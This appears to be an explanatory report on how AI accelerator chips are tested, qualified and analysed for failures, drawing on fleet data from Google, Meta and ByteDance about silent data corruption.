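The expected answers in a scan test come from the netlist, whichever fault model engineers choose. Suppose the instruction set requires D to be 0 when A, B and C are all 1, but the designer used an OR gate by mistake. The netlist contains that OR gate, so the test software predicts that D will be 1, and every well-made copy gives 1 and passes.

Scan test compares a copy with its netlist rather than with the instruction set. A pass is therefore evidence that the factory copied the design correctly, but not that the design is right. Adding more tests doesn't help detect design errors, because their expected answers would come from the same netlist.

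McDermott notes that Intel had shipped over a million Pentiums before anyone caught the division bug. The bug was in the design, which the chips reproduced correctly, so even a perfect scan test would have passed them.

Factories do run some tests at the level of the instruction set, called functional tests, in which the chip runs short programs, usually from its own cache. These could reveal a design bug if the expected results came from the instruction set and not from the netlist. But they are much shorter than the tests in post-silicon validation, so they would probably also miss a bug that validation missed.

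### Running real software in the factory

In a system-level test, engineers put the chip on a board with the memory and other equipment it needs, start an operating system and run demanding applications. If the system crashes or gives a wrong result, the chip fails.

Polian and colleagues give three main reasons this finds defects that earlier tests miss. Some defects don't fit the standard fault models, such as one that makes a circuit too slow only at a certain voltage and temperature. Others are in places that test-generation software handles badly, such as the boundary between parts of a chip that run on different clocks. The rest appear only when several parts of the system interact. In some cases, a faulty connection failed only when the temperature difference between two blocks exceeded a threshold. A scan test of either block alone would be unlikely to recreate that difference.

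JohnDavid Lancaster, a hardware engineer at IBM Research, told Semiconductor Engineering that IBM tests its AI accelerators by running AI programs at unfavourable voltages and temperatures and checking every bit of the results. Accelerators are easier to test than general-purpose processors in one respect, because engineers know what kinds of operations the chips will perform. But Lancaster says the variety of number formats can make it hard to work out the exact result to expect.

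System-level test has no accepted measure of coverage, the share of possible defects that its programs would expose. Engineers can report which programs a chip ran, but calculating coverage would require simulating billions of clock cycles for every possible fault, which is impractical.

Some manufacturers also skip the system-level test for most chips. They may run it on every chip while a factory process is new and later test only samples. Others use earlier measurements to predict which chips are risky and select those for testing. Polian and colleagues cite work on 230,000 dies in which this kind of selection cut the cost of testing by up to 7% for a production lot. The buyer of an accelerator can't tell whether their copy had a system-level test unless the manufacturer provides the test record.

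### Repair, disabled blocks and grades

Many defective chips are still usable. Designers include spare rows and columns in memories, which the factory can substitute for faulty ones. Connections between dies may also have spare lanes, and some links can run at reduced width if too many lanes fail.

Processing blocks are too large to add extra ones only as spares, but an accelerator has so many that it can work without a few. The full design of NVIDIA's H100 has 144 blocks called streaming multiprocessors. The version for server modules has 132 switched on, and the original plug-in card has 114. If each block had an independent 1% chance of a defect, only 24% of dies would have 144 working blocks, but nearly all would have at least 132. To give every customer the same product, the factory must also switch off good blocks on the better dies.

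Two accelerators with the same model number can therefore have different blocks switched off, and either may contain defects the manufacturer knows about. These defects are harmless as long as the faulty blocks stay off, but a pass applies only to the circuits in use.

At final test, the factory also sorts chips into grades, a process called binning. Chips that run faster or use less power can go into more expensive products, and the manufacturer can set each product's performance limits at this stage. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Semiconductors Require An Integrated Test Solution* recommends also sorting by intended application, which would help manufacturers choose well-matched dies to package together.

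### Estimating how many defective chips get through

Manufacturers measure escapes in defective parts per million (DPM). A formula that Williams and Brown published in 1981 estimates DPM from the yield, Y (the share of manufactured chips with no defects), and the fault coverage, T.

Suppose a chip has n possible faults, each with the same probability p, and that one fault doesn't make another more likely. The yield is then (1 − p)^n. A test with coverage T checks for Tn of the faults, so the share of chips that pass is (1 − p)^(Tn), which equals Y^T. Dividing the share of good chips by the share that pass gives Y^(1−T). The remaining chips that passed are defective:

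defect level = 1 − Y^(1−T)

At a yield of 50%, coverage of 99% leaves about 6,900 defective parts per million (DPM). Coverage of 99.9% leaves about 690, and 99.99% leaves about 69, so even a fraction of a percent more coverage greatly reduces the number of defective chips that pass.

Large chips also need higher coverage than small ones. *Memory Testing Under Different Stress Conditions* (2007) combines the Williams-Brown formula with a simple estimate of yield, Y = e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90%, and 99% coverage leaves about 1,000 DPM. An accelerator die of eight square centimetres has a yield of 45%, and the same coverage leaves about 8,000 DPM.

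### Where the formula breaks down

Defects tend to cluster, so a faulty chip often has several faults, which makes it easier to catch because a test has to expose only one of them. De Sousa (2000), in *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect*, derives a formula that accounts for this. With a yield of 50%, coverage of 99% and a degree of clustering that de Sousa considers typical, it predicts about 2,600 DPM, compared with 6,900 without clustering.

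Clustering makes the Williams-Brown estimate too pessimistic, but assuming that the fault model describes real defects can make it far too optimistic. With 100% coverage, the formula predicts no escapes, yet the four tests in the earlier example would miss a flaw inside the OR gate. De Sousa notes that the formula has fitted production data poorly when engineers used stuck-at coverage for T.

The connection between fault models and defects can be weak. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate for defects whose effect depends only on the current inputs, not on timing or earlier inputs. For over 90% of the chips that tests detect with such defects, the bits required by the fault model don't explain the detection.

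This is possible because a test for one fault usually needs particular values in only a small share of a chip's storage cells. The software often fills the rest at random, and those bits may happen to expose a different defect. Scan tests evidently catch many defects by luck. They are still useful, but 99% coverage doesn't mean that a test catches 99% of defective chips. T in the formula should be the share of real defects that a test would expose, which nobody knows for a new accelerator.

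Coverage also depends on test conditions such as voltage. For one type of short circuit, *Memory Testing Under Different Stress Conditions* estimates coverage of 98.92% at 1.0 volt and 95.15% at 1.65 volts. Testing at the higher voltage would let through 4.4 times as many defective chips. Intel's engineers found additional defective processors in system-level tests when they lowered the supply voltage by as little as 0.01 volts.

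These conditions are difficult to get right. A scan test can switch many more transistors at once than ordinary software does, which may lower the supply voltage enough to make a good chip fail. Conversely, tests that target only the right combination of 1s and 0s can miss a marginal defect. Sandeep Bhatia of Google told Semiconductor Engineering that such a defect may cause an error only when the supply voltage reaches a particular level, and that ordinary programs can make the voltage fluctuate sharply.

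Mitra and colleagues conclude that manufacturers cannot accurately estimate how many defective chips they ship. They report that defective chips that passed testing are at least ten times as common in Google's data centres as industry targets allow, so the estimates in use have been much too low.

### A few minutes per chip

Longer tests can catch more defects, but according to Mitra and colleagues, manufacturers often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical and system-level tests lasting hours as infeasible in the factory.

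On a production line, testing a million chips for five minutes each would take about ten testers running day and night for a year, and testing them for an hour each would take 114. The testers also have to supply high currents and remove the resulting heat, since some AI accelerators draw 1,200 amps.

Direct cost is a less convincing explanation for such expensive products. Hamdioui calculated that a tester in 2000 cost about 4.5 cents a second to run. An hour at that rate would cost $162, which is little compared with a $20,000 package, although modern testers may cost more to run. Adam Cron of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that test time "seems negotiable" when the aim is to catch defects that silently corrupt data.

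For now, manufacturers have to choose a small set of tests. Lancaster says that finding the smallest sufficient set requires a lot of failure data from the first chips. Better methods may take much longer. Mitra and colleagues see promise in a method that checks small regions of a circuit with nearly every possible combination of inputs, without relying on a detailed model of the defects. It could need 10 to 100 times as many test patterns, so they propose running it in data centres, where a chip can spend hours under test.

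## Reliability testing and failure analysis

A chip that gives correct results when it leaves the factory may still fail a month or ten years later. Engineers usually draw this risk as a bathtub-shaped curve. The failure rate starts high because some chips have hidden flaws, such as a nearly broken wire, that become faults after a little use. It falls as those chips fail, stays low for years, and rises again as the rest wear out.

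Manufacturers use burn-in to remove early failures, and qualification to estimate how well a design will hold up over the years. Both involve running chips hot and at high voltage. Manufacturers sell the chips that survive burn-in, but in qualification they test a sample and apply the result to the other chips of that design. IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025), an international standard for long high-temperature testing, describes the full test as mainly for qualification and monitoring, and a short version as one that can screen out early failures.

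### Burn-in of chips for sale

Burn-in of a finished package typically takes 24 to 48 hours, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Easing The Stress For Package-Level Burn-In*. Most AI packages go through it, but consumer chips rarely do.

A day or two can be enough because stress speeds up ageing. For voltage, engineers estimate the effect with this formula:

acceleration factor = (stress voltage ÷ normal voltage)^N

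For most defects, N is between 20 and 40. Raising the voltage by a third (a ratio of 1.33) speeds up failure about 300 times if N is 20, and 90,000 times if N is 40. One hour of burn-in could equal 12 days of normal use for one kind of defect and ten years for another. High voltage works well for exposing thin insulation that is close to breaking down, while heat is more effective at exposing gaps in the metal connections.

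Burn-in can also damage good chips. A hot transistor leaks more current, which heats it further, and the temperature can rise uncontrollably. Vernon Rogers of Aehr Test Systems, which makes burn-in equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that chips of the same design on the same wafer can differ by up to 30% in idle power. The equipment therefore has to control each chip's temperature separately.

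Large accelerators make burn-in harder. Israni gives the example of a wafer with 80 compute dies that each draw 350 watts during burn-in. Together they would need 28 kilowatts, but current equipment can handle only about 3.5 kilowatts per wafer. The factory could stress ten dies at a time, but a two-hour job would then take 16 hours. It could instead stress 40 at a time with only a quarter of each die's cores and memory active. In finished packages, the compute dies, memory stacks and optical parts can differ in temperature by more than 50°C, so equipment that controls a single temperature stresses some parts too much and others too little.

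Some manufacturers burn in only a sample of their chips once a product seems reliable. Claude Castiglione of the packaging company Amkor says that if very few chips fail in the first three months or so, customers may reduce burn-in to 10% or 20% of production.

### Qualifying a design from a sample

Manufacturers usually qualify chips using *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), a standard from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body. Its main test is high-temperature operating life. The manufacturer runs 231 chips, 77 from each of three separate production batches, for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at 125°C and at least their maximum rated voltage. It then checks the chips against their specification, and none may fail.

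Other tests target the package. Temperature cycling repeatedly heats and cools 25 chips from each of three batches, for example 700 times between −55°C and 125°C or 2,300 times between 0°C and 100°C. The package's materials expand by different amounts, so each cycle strains the joints between them.

For the humidity test, another 75 chips spend 1,000 hours at 85°C and 85% humidity with the power on, which encourages corrosion. Manufacturers can instead run the test at 130°C for 96 hours. JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* treats the shorter test as equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85°C for parts that absorb moisture quickly. In both versions, the chips must use as little power as possible, because their own heat would dry them out.

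These samples are small, so even if none of the 75 chips fails, the manufacturer can say with 90% confidence only that at most 3.1% of all copies would fail the same test.

JEDEC has revised the standard twice since 2018, in December 2022 and August 2025, so current plans may differ in detail. The life-test sample of three batches of 77 predates the 2018 edition, since NASA (2023) quotes it from an earlier one.

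Under the 2018 edition, a manufacturer may also test a third of the usual sample for a single expensive product, and may use one batch instead of three for a new design in a family that has already qualified. An accelerator could therefore qualify with 77 chips instead of 231, with some of the evidence coming from related products. The edition also excludes any failure whose cause was unrelated to the test conditions.

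### From 231 chips to a failure rate

Suppose all 231 chips survive 1,000 hours at 125°C, and customers will run the chips at 55°C. To convert test time into years of use, engineers commonly use the Arrhenius equation, which describes how heat speeds up chemical and physical changes:

acceleration factor = e^((E ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_stress))

The temperatures are in kelvin, so T_use is 328 and T_stress is 398. The constant k is 8.617 × 10^-5 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly a given kind of wear depends on temperature. With the common value of 0.7 eV, the exponent is about 4.35 and the acceleration factor is about 78, so each hour in the oven counts as about 78 hours of use and the whole test as nearly nine years.

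The 231 chips ran for a combined 231,000 hours, equivalent to about 18 million hours at 55°C, and none failed. This sets an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If such a test would produce m failures on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which is 40% when m is 0.92. Engineers therefore say with 60% confidence that the true average is below 0.92. Dividing 0.92 by 18 million hours gives an upper bound of about 51 failures per billion hours.

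A data-centre operator with 100,000 of these chips would run them for a combined 876 million hours a year. At 51 failures per billion hours, about 45 would fail each year. This is an upper bound, so the real number could be far lower. But the bound isn't very secure, because a design that lost 45 chips a year would still pass the test without a failure 40% of the time.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions:

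| Change to the example | Upper bound on failures a year among 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| 90% confidence instead of 60% | 112 |
| 77 chips tested instead of 231 | 134 |
| Activation energy of 0.4 eV instead of 0.7 eV | 289 |
| Chips run at 85°C instead of 55°C | 356 |

The activation energy is particularly uncertain because each kind of wear has its own value, and a chip undergoes several kinds at once. JEDEC warns that at 0.4 eV the same 1,000 hours represent only 1.4 years of use. IEC also allows the oven temperature to vary by 5°C either way, and if the chips were actually at 120°C, the bound would rise from 45 to 58.

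The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant over time, which NASA lists among the assumptions to remember or verify. If it does, 231 chips running for nine years give the same evidence as about 2,060 chips running for one. Without this assumption, the test supports only the claim, with 60% confidence, that no more than 0.4% of chips would fail within the nine years. That is 400 out of 100,000, or about 45 a year if the failures are evenly spread, but they could all come in the first few months. The test also does not cover the tenth year, when wear-out might begin.

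JEDEC has a separate test for early failures, which lasts only 48 to 168 hours but needs many more chips. To show with 60% confidence that no more than 1,000 chips per million fail early, a manufacturer must test 916 chips without a failure. For 100 per million, it must test 9,163.

JEDEC notes that estimating a failure rate usually takes larger samples than qualification does. Reducing the bound in the example from 45 failures a year to 5 would take about 2,080 chips. At $20,000 each, the low end of Israni's estimate for an AI package, those chips would be worth over $41 million.

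### What the stress leaves out

The 1,000-hour test speeds up some kinds of wear much more than others. Texas Instruments' *Comparison of Design-Based Approach vs. HTOL Approach* (2024) describes it as adequate in most cases for testing the gradual breakdown of insulation. But it generally does little to accelerate electromigration, in which current pushes metal atoms along a wire until it breaks, or hot-carrier damage, in which fast-moving electrons degrade a transistor. Both depend on how fast the circuit switches, and the clock in these tests normally runs well below full speed. The chips also typically run scan patterns and built-in self-tests, which make it very hard to reproduce the worst conditions that real programs would create.

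Texas Instruments was arguing for calculating a processor's lifetime from its design, so it had a reason to stress these weaknesses. But Israni, who favours more burn-in, also says that the test can't easily reproduce the changing load on a working accelerator. He adds that tests of individual dies miss failures that arise from their interaction with the package, such as deteriorating connections between dies.

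JEDEC expects manufacturers to study the main kinds of wear one by one when they introduce a new manufacturing process or material, but they don't have to repeat that work for each new product. Much of the evidence about how long an accelerator will last can therefore come from tests that weren't run on that accelerator.

Customers may also use a chip more harshly than the qualification plan assumed, in which case the qualification results are weak evidence of how reliable it will be. Nitza Basoco of the test-equipment maker Teradyne says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Identifying Sources Of Silent Data Corruption* that some chips were meant to run at maximum voltage, frequency and power only for short periods, but now run that way most of the time.

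Qualification is even weaker evidence about silent errors. The manufacturer counts a chip as failed only if the electrical tests after the stress detect a problem. A chip that multiplies a few unusual pairs of numbers incorrectly could pass those tests. If only one chip in a thousand had this defect, a sample of 231 would probably not include one.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

When a chip fails, in the factory or in use, the manufacturer may try to find out why. Engineers first have to reproduce the failure, often by repeating a test at different voltages, temperatures and clock speeds. They then narrow down its location, from the whole package to a block and eventually to a few transistors or wires.

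For a fault in the logic, engineers can start with scan tests. In the small circuit described earlier, A and B feed an AND gate whose output is wire N, and an OR gate combines N with C. Suppose a chip fails only the test that loads 0, 1 and 0 into A, B and C. Of the ten stuck-at faults, only A stuck at 1 fits this result. If the chip instead fails only the test that loads 1, 1 and 0, then A, B or N could be stuck at 0. No further scan test can distinguish these three faults, because each of them keeps N at 0 whatever the inputs are.

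Daniel Simoncelli of Advantest told Semiconductor Engineering that a failing bit doesn't show which of an accelerator's thousands of cores produced it, so the test equipment needs a map of the scan network to trace the bit to its core.

Engineers can then look for the fault through the back of the chip, since infrared light passes through silicon. A faulty transistor may give off a faint glow that a sensitive camera can detect. If a chip fails only under certain conditions, engineers can run a test at the edge of failure while moving a laser across the circuit. The laser slightly changes how the transistors behave, and a place where it turns a pass into a failure is a good candidate for the fault's location. *A Multi-Modal Diagnostic Workflow for Marginal Scan Transition Failures* (2026) combines scan diagnosis, a glow-detecting camera and several laser methods to find the cause of a failure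 that depended on both temperature and voltage. Such failures are becoming more common in advanced chips, and often neither scan diagnosis nor any one optical method can locate them alone.

Imaging with light cannot distinguish individual transistors in the newest chips. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* describes three investigations of circuits made with a 2-nanometre process. Engineers used light emitted by the circuits to narrow the search for the fault, then touched individual parts of the circuit with tiny probes under an electron microscope. They then cut a cross-section through the fault, imaged it and analysed its materials.

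Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells equipment for this work, describes a similar sequence for advanced chips. Engineers locate the fault, remove layers of the chip until they reach it, probe the exposed circuit, and cut out a thin slice to examine under a more powerful electron microscope. The process may produce an image of the broken wire, but it leaves the chip unusable.

### A crack in a phone processor

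Some investigations can be less destructive. In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis*, Bisgin, Garsi and colleagues (2025) compared two Apple A12 processors from iPhones, one working and one faulty.

The researchers first measured the current through the working and faulty processors as they raised the voltage. The current followed a curve in the working processor but rose in a straight line in the faulty one, as it would through a simple resistor, which suggested a short circuit. They then switched the voltage on and off repeatedly and used an infrared camera to look for anything that warmed and cooled in step. They found a hot spot at the corner of a small component on the underside of the faulty package. They found none in the working one, although the camera could detect temperature differences of ten millionths of a degree.

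To trace the current, they placed a thin diamond plate, four millimetres across, over the same spot. Flaws in the diamond glow red under a green laser, and a magnetic field changes how that glow responds to microwaves, so a camera can map the field above a wire that carries current. In the working package, the current split between two paths, while in the faulty one all of it took one path to the hot spot. An X-ray scan then showed a crack through the component's power and ground layers.

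The four methods agree, and the comparison with a working processor makes it unlikely that the hot spot was an artefact. The diamond's contribution is harder to judge, because the infrared camera had already found the right corner and all five researchers work for the company that makes the diamond microscope. The study doesn't establish whether the crack formed in the factory, in the phone or during removal from the phone.

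### Evidence that disappears during the search

Advanced packages make failure analysis harder because the fault may be deep inside a stack of dies. Kottur, Takia and colleagues surveyed about a hundred people in the industry for *Failure Analysis in Transition* (2026). When asked which new technology was hardest to analyse, 54% chose hybrid bonding, which joins dies copper to copper, without solder. Opening a package can change the path of a crack, smear the boundary between two materials, or remove the evidence.

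Probing can also damage the newest transistors. For the gate-all-around type, in which the control electrode surrounds the channel that carries the current, 56% of respondents called this the main problem. When asked which methods most needed improvement, 72% chose non-destructive ones. Some respondents said traditional failure analysis was becoming too slow and expensive, and sometimes couldn't establish the true cause. A voluntary survey of this size gives only a rough idea of industry opinion, but equipment suppliers would have had little reason to invent these complaints.

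### What happened to the chips Google sent back

Mitra and colleagues report how often this work succeeds for defective chips from Google's data centres. Google returned some of them to the companies that supplied them, with these results:

| Result | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| No trouble found: the vendor couldn't make the chip misbehave | 36% |
| Early-life failure: the chip failed a vendor test that it had previously passed | 29% |
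| Test gap fixed: the vendor developed a new test for similar defects | 18% |
| Test gap open: the vendor knew of the gap but had no successful test for it | 10% |
| Damaged between the data centre and the vendor | 7% |

These percentages apply only to the chips Google sent back, which were fewer than 10% of the defective chips it had detected. Google chose chips that seemed worth the effort of diagnosing and replaced most of the others, because diagnosing a chip can take many engineers several months. Since 18% of the returned chips led to a new test, fewer than 2% of all the detected chips did.

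When a vendor tests a suspect chip returned by Google and reports "no trouble found", the chip may still be defective. Vendors often can't run Google's full workloads, for technical, logistical and legal reasons. They tend to repeat their own manufacturing tests under a wider range of conditions, and a defective chip that passed those tests once may well pass again. Harsher conditions don't necessarily help, because they can make good chips fail too. Some returned chips, however, have no manufacturing defects. The error may have come from a design bug, or Google may have returned a whole group of chips because it couldn't tell which one was at fault.

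The early-life failures are important because they occurred despite burn-in. The true share could differ somewhat from 29%, because a chip with a marginal defect might pass a test one day and fail it the next without having deteriorated, and the vendor would then misclassify it.

### From one defect to a better test

When an investigation succeeds, the manufacturer can correct the process that caused the defect or write a test that catches similar ones. Sriram Sankar of Meta told Semiconductor Engineering that sharing data from the company's data centres with vendors had helped fix a large percentage of the faults caused by test escapes. Intel also has a test program that varies the data in its calculations more widely, because some defects cause errors only with particular numbers.

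In *Defect Mechanisms Responsible for Silent Data Errors*, Shamsa and Lerner (2024) present Intel's analysis as the first detailed study of the physical defects that cause silent errors. Lerner had said at a 2023 conference that Intel saw no new kinds of defect, that timing errors were the largest group, and that incomplete connections were more common than other defects. He also saw little evidence that ageing was responsible. Semiconductor Engineering's *Screening For Silent Data Errors* also traces silent errors to signals that arrive late, mainly because a wire is too narrow or a connection between layers is poor.

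This helps manufacturers choose what to test for, but not where to look. Sandeep Bhatia of Google said that in the chips his team had examined closely, the defects were random and in a different place on every chip. Finding one bad connection may therefore not help engineers locate the next.

### Why failure analysis can't certify a healthy chip

Every investigation described here began with a symptom, such as a failed test, a crash or an unexpected current. Engineers used the symptom to decide what to repeat and to judge whether they were getting closer to the cause, and they would have no starting point with a chip that showed no symptoms.

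Engineers cannot realistically search an entire die for a defect. Indranil De of PDF Solutions, which makes inspection equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that a big NVIDIA die has well over 100 billion contacts to its transistors. The slices that engineers examine in the most powerful electron microscopes are usually no more than about 100 nanometres thick. A large die can be 33 millimetres long, so cutting it all up would produce about 330,000 slices.

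Laboratories can image a chip at lower resolution to look for deliberate alterations, but a clear picture of a connection doesn't show whether a signal passes through it on time. Cutting up the chip would also destroy the copy the owner wanted to use, and the next copy could still have a random defect.

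## Errors that remain in chips that passed

Failure analysis requires a symptom, and the owner of a single chip may wait years to see one. Companies with very large fleets of chips see enough failures to count them, and several have published the results. They worry most about silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without any error signal, so the program continues using it.

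### Google's count

Mitra and colleagues estimate that manufacturing tests missed about 5,000 defective chips per million in Google's data centres, counted over the chips' whole time in service. The industry expects 100 to 500 per million. The estimate is based on the roughly 0.5% of Google's chips that suppliers replace because of such defects. It includes flawed chips that worked at first and broke later, but not chips with design bugs.

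Google notices many of these chips because they crash the operating system or trip a built-in check. But it estimates that about 1,000 per million can also corrupt data silently. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 server platforms, which covered four generations, several vendors and factory processes from 22 to 5 nanometres. Newer platforms weren't clearly better, although their chips had gone through more manufacturing tests. The newest platform had a fairly low rate of 625 per million, but its chips had less time to fail.

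The true figures are probably higher, because Google counts a chip as defective only if a program has shown it corrupting data. Its engineers often thought a set of tests was thorough because it had almost stopped finding defective chips, but further testing found many more.

To measure how often defective accelerators make mistakes, Google added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked time, or about one every 45 days. At that rate, a two-day test running ordinary training programs would have about a 4% chance of catching a defective chip.

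This helps explain why Google found most defective machines late. For one widely used platform, Mitra and colleagues list the methods in the order Google applied them, and each row counts only machines that the earlier methods had missed:

| How Google found the defective machine | Share | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| A few days of tests after installation, before any real work | 12% | 479 |
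| Later tests, in idle time or with the machine out of service | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crash records and other signs of trouble | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

59% of the defective machines passed every test and were identified only by how they behaved in use. Under one rule, Google suspects a processor core if the machine's kernel, the central part of the operating system, crashes at least five times in 30 days, in at least three different parts of its code, with at least 80% of the crashes on that core. A software bug would tend to cause crashes in the same part of the code, on any core. In over 70% of these cases, further tests showed that the suspected core was corrupting data.

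### Faulty GPUs at ByteDance

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the large clusters that the Chinese company ByteDance uses to train language models. Ten had failed stress tests based on real workloads, and 13 had disrupted actual training. Some crashed a program at a point where its code was correct, because the GPU had miscalculated something earlier. Others caused a sudden jump in the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same saved state, and the loss jumped in six of them, often at different steps.

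Standard tests miss most such GPUs. Among those that ByteDance had confirmed as defective, hardware diagnostic tools found 30% and a stress program called GPU-Burn found 20%. A tool that searches for inputs likely to expose errors found 37.5%.

One reason is that many of these GPUs fail only in particular kinds of arithmetic. The researchers tested matrix multiplication on four of them in six number formats. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit floating-point formats. Three made errors with 32-bit numbers and three with 64-bit numbers, but only two made errors with both. All four would have passed a test that used only the 16-bit formats, which AI training relies on heavily.

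Errors can also depend on the input values. In another experiment, one GPU multiplied 32-bit matrices incorrectly only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. Some GPUs repeated their error every time engineers replayed the training steps that had been flagged. The lowest rate was one error in 100 million replays.

The GPUs' own monitoring showed none of this, with temperatures, clock speeds and performance counters that looked the same as on healthy GPUs. The errors also didn't correlate with the counts from error-correcting codes (ECC), the extra bits that let a memory detect and repair changes in stored data. ECC can't detect a number that the chip calculated wrongly but stored correctly.

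Zheng and colleagues suggest that large, complex arithmetic circuits are more likely to fail than matrix units. Four GPUs are too few to establish this, and other researchers have found faulty matrix units. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from a second ByteDance team, traced one GPU's errors to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit. That unit's ordinary arithmetic circuits gave the right answers for the same inputs.

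Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, found a similar fault in NVIDIA's RTX GPUs. They chose inputs whose correct results were all whole numbers. A faulty GPU returned 405,613.25 instead of 405,760, and the researchers could tell from the fraction that it was wrong without comparing it with a healthy GPU's result. Some of their GPUs also failed more often on large matrices than on short tests.

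Lei and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training as it ran. They found 18 incidents of silent corruption, which they traced to 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At this rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one incident every eight days. Other companies report similar rates. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta, which attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

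The team also ran the vendor's diagnostics, which take hours, on eight machines known to be faulty, and the diagnostics identified two of them. All eight had passed stress tests before joining the cluster, so their faults were unusually hard to detect. Elsewhere, such diagnostics have caught about 70% of faulty machines. How well a test appears to work therefore depends on which defective chips earlier tests have already removed.

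The two ByteDance teams disagree about whether memory was a source of silent errors. Zheng and colleagues say it wasn't, because ECC protects it. But one of the eight machines had a GPU that changed one bit of a stored number without triggering ECC, which suggests that ECC can fail.

### What the wrong results look like

Operators can study only the defects they catch. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by putting faults into a simulated chip. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, used the netlist of a data-centre GPU, cut down to two processing blocks. In each simulation they held one wire at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small programs, and compared the contents of memory with those from a fault-free run. The work took over three million simulator-hours.

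About 28,000 of the simulations ended with the program hanging or the chip reporting an error. Another 25,000 ended in silent corruption, so nearly half of the faults that visibly affected a program gave no warning.

Training software often checks for infinities and for "not a number", a special value that marks an invalid result. These made up only 1% of the corrupted values. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary numbers. In floating-point results, the errors most often affected the less significant bits, so many were probably small.

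Even so, rare values can trigger a warning in a large program. When Yi and colleagues ran a small language model on one type of faulty GPU, all 220 requests produced a "not a number" warning. Each request involves so many calculations that even an uncommon error has many chances to occur.

The damage also depended on where the fault was. Faults in control circuits, which schedule the work, often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a processing block's output. Faults in arithmetic circuits usually corrupted less, but those circuits take up most of the chip, so most possible fault locations are in them.

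The simulation is better evidence of the forms corruption takes than of how common each form is. The output memory initially held zeros, so whenever a fault prevented the GPU from storing a result, the researchers saw a zero. In a real program, the memory might contain an old number instead. The researchers also simulated only permanently stuck wires. They expect other defects to produce similar patterns because the errors would spread through the same circuits. That is plausible, but simulating stuck wires can't establish how often a marginal connection fails as voltage and temperature change.

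### Factory defects or gradual decline

Only 25% of ByteDance's confirmed cases appeared during burn-in before deployment. Another 25% appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Zheng and colleagues conclude that deterioration in use, not manufacturing defects, caused the errors. They add that a GPU's error rate typically rose after errors began. According to a vendor's analysis, long periods of intensive calculation had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits.

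Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects for these errors. They say some defects cause errors from the first day, while others start as hidden flaws and worsen with use. They don't think ordinary ageing is responsible, because the chips usually fail long before the end of their expected lives. Intel's study of silent errors also found little sign of ageing.

ByteDance's dates don't show whether a GPU was defective when it left the factory or deteriorated later, because they record when engineers noticed an error, not when the GPU first became capable of making it. A GPU that fails once in 100 million replays could have been defective from the start without anyone noticing for a year. Rising error rates are better evidence of deterioration, but a hidden factory flaw that gets worse would also produce them.

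The errors seem to come more from a limited number of bad chips than from normal wear. Wear should make many GPUs of the same age and workload start to fail at around the same time, but Zheng and colleagues describe defective GPUs as rare and independent of each other. Lei and colleagues found fewer incidents as they removed faulty GPUs, with 13 in the first half of the monitoring period and five in the second, although 18 incidents is a small sample and some came from the same GPU.

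The two explanations may largely describe the same process, in which a manufacturing flaw makes a chip vulnerable and use then causes it to fail. *Deterministic in-fleet scan test for a cloud computing platform* (Trock, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2024) reports an industry consensus that such errors are usually timing failures, because transistors change speed with age and operating conditions. A slightly poor connection might delay a signal so that it only just arrives in time when the chip is new. A year of heavy use could then make the signal late, while the same ageing would do no harm in a well-made chip of the same design.

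Google's data are better for estimating how common defective chips are, since its fleet is large and includes chips from several vendors. They are weaker evidence about causes, because vendors examined fewer than 10% of the defective chips Google detected. ByteDance's evidence about what triggers the errors is much stronger, because it could experiment on the faulty GPUs. But Zheng and colleagues don't give the size of the fleet or the GPU models, so their 23 cases can't be used to estimate how many GPUs are defective or how quickly other models deteriorate.

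### Testing chips in service

Whichever explanation is right, a test before installation will miss chips that fail later, so operators keep testing after installation. Meta reported in 2025 that silent corruption affected about one device in a thousand, in line with Google's estimate.

Meta tests its machines in two ways. Fleetscanner runs tests while a machine is out of service for maintenance, such as a firmware upgrade, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs much shorter tests alongside ordinary programs and can cover the fleet in days.

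Earlier results from Meta (2022), for general-purpose processors, suggest that longer tests and frequent tests are both necessary. Meta used Fleetscanner for the longer tests and Ripple for the frequent ones. Either method could find 70% of the defective processors detected, though Ripple took about 15 days and Fleetscanner about six months. Only Fleetscanner found another 23%, and only Ripple found the remaining 7%. By the time Meta reported these results, Fleetscanner had used about 127 years of machine time.

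A third Meta tool, Hardware Sentinel, looks for program errors that cluster on particular cores, as Google's rule for kernel crashes does. It runs no tests, but Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

#### Stored scan patterns

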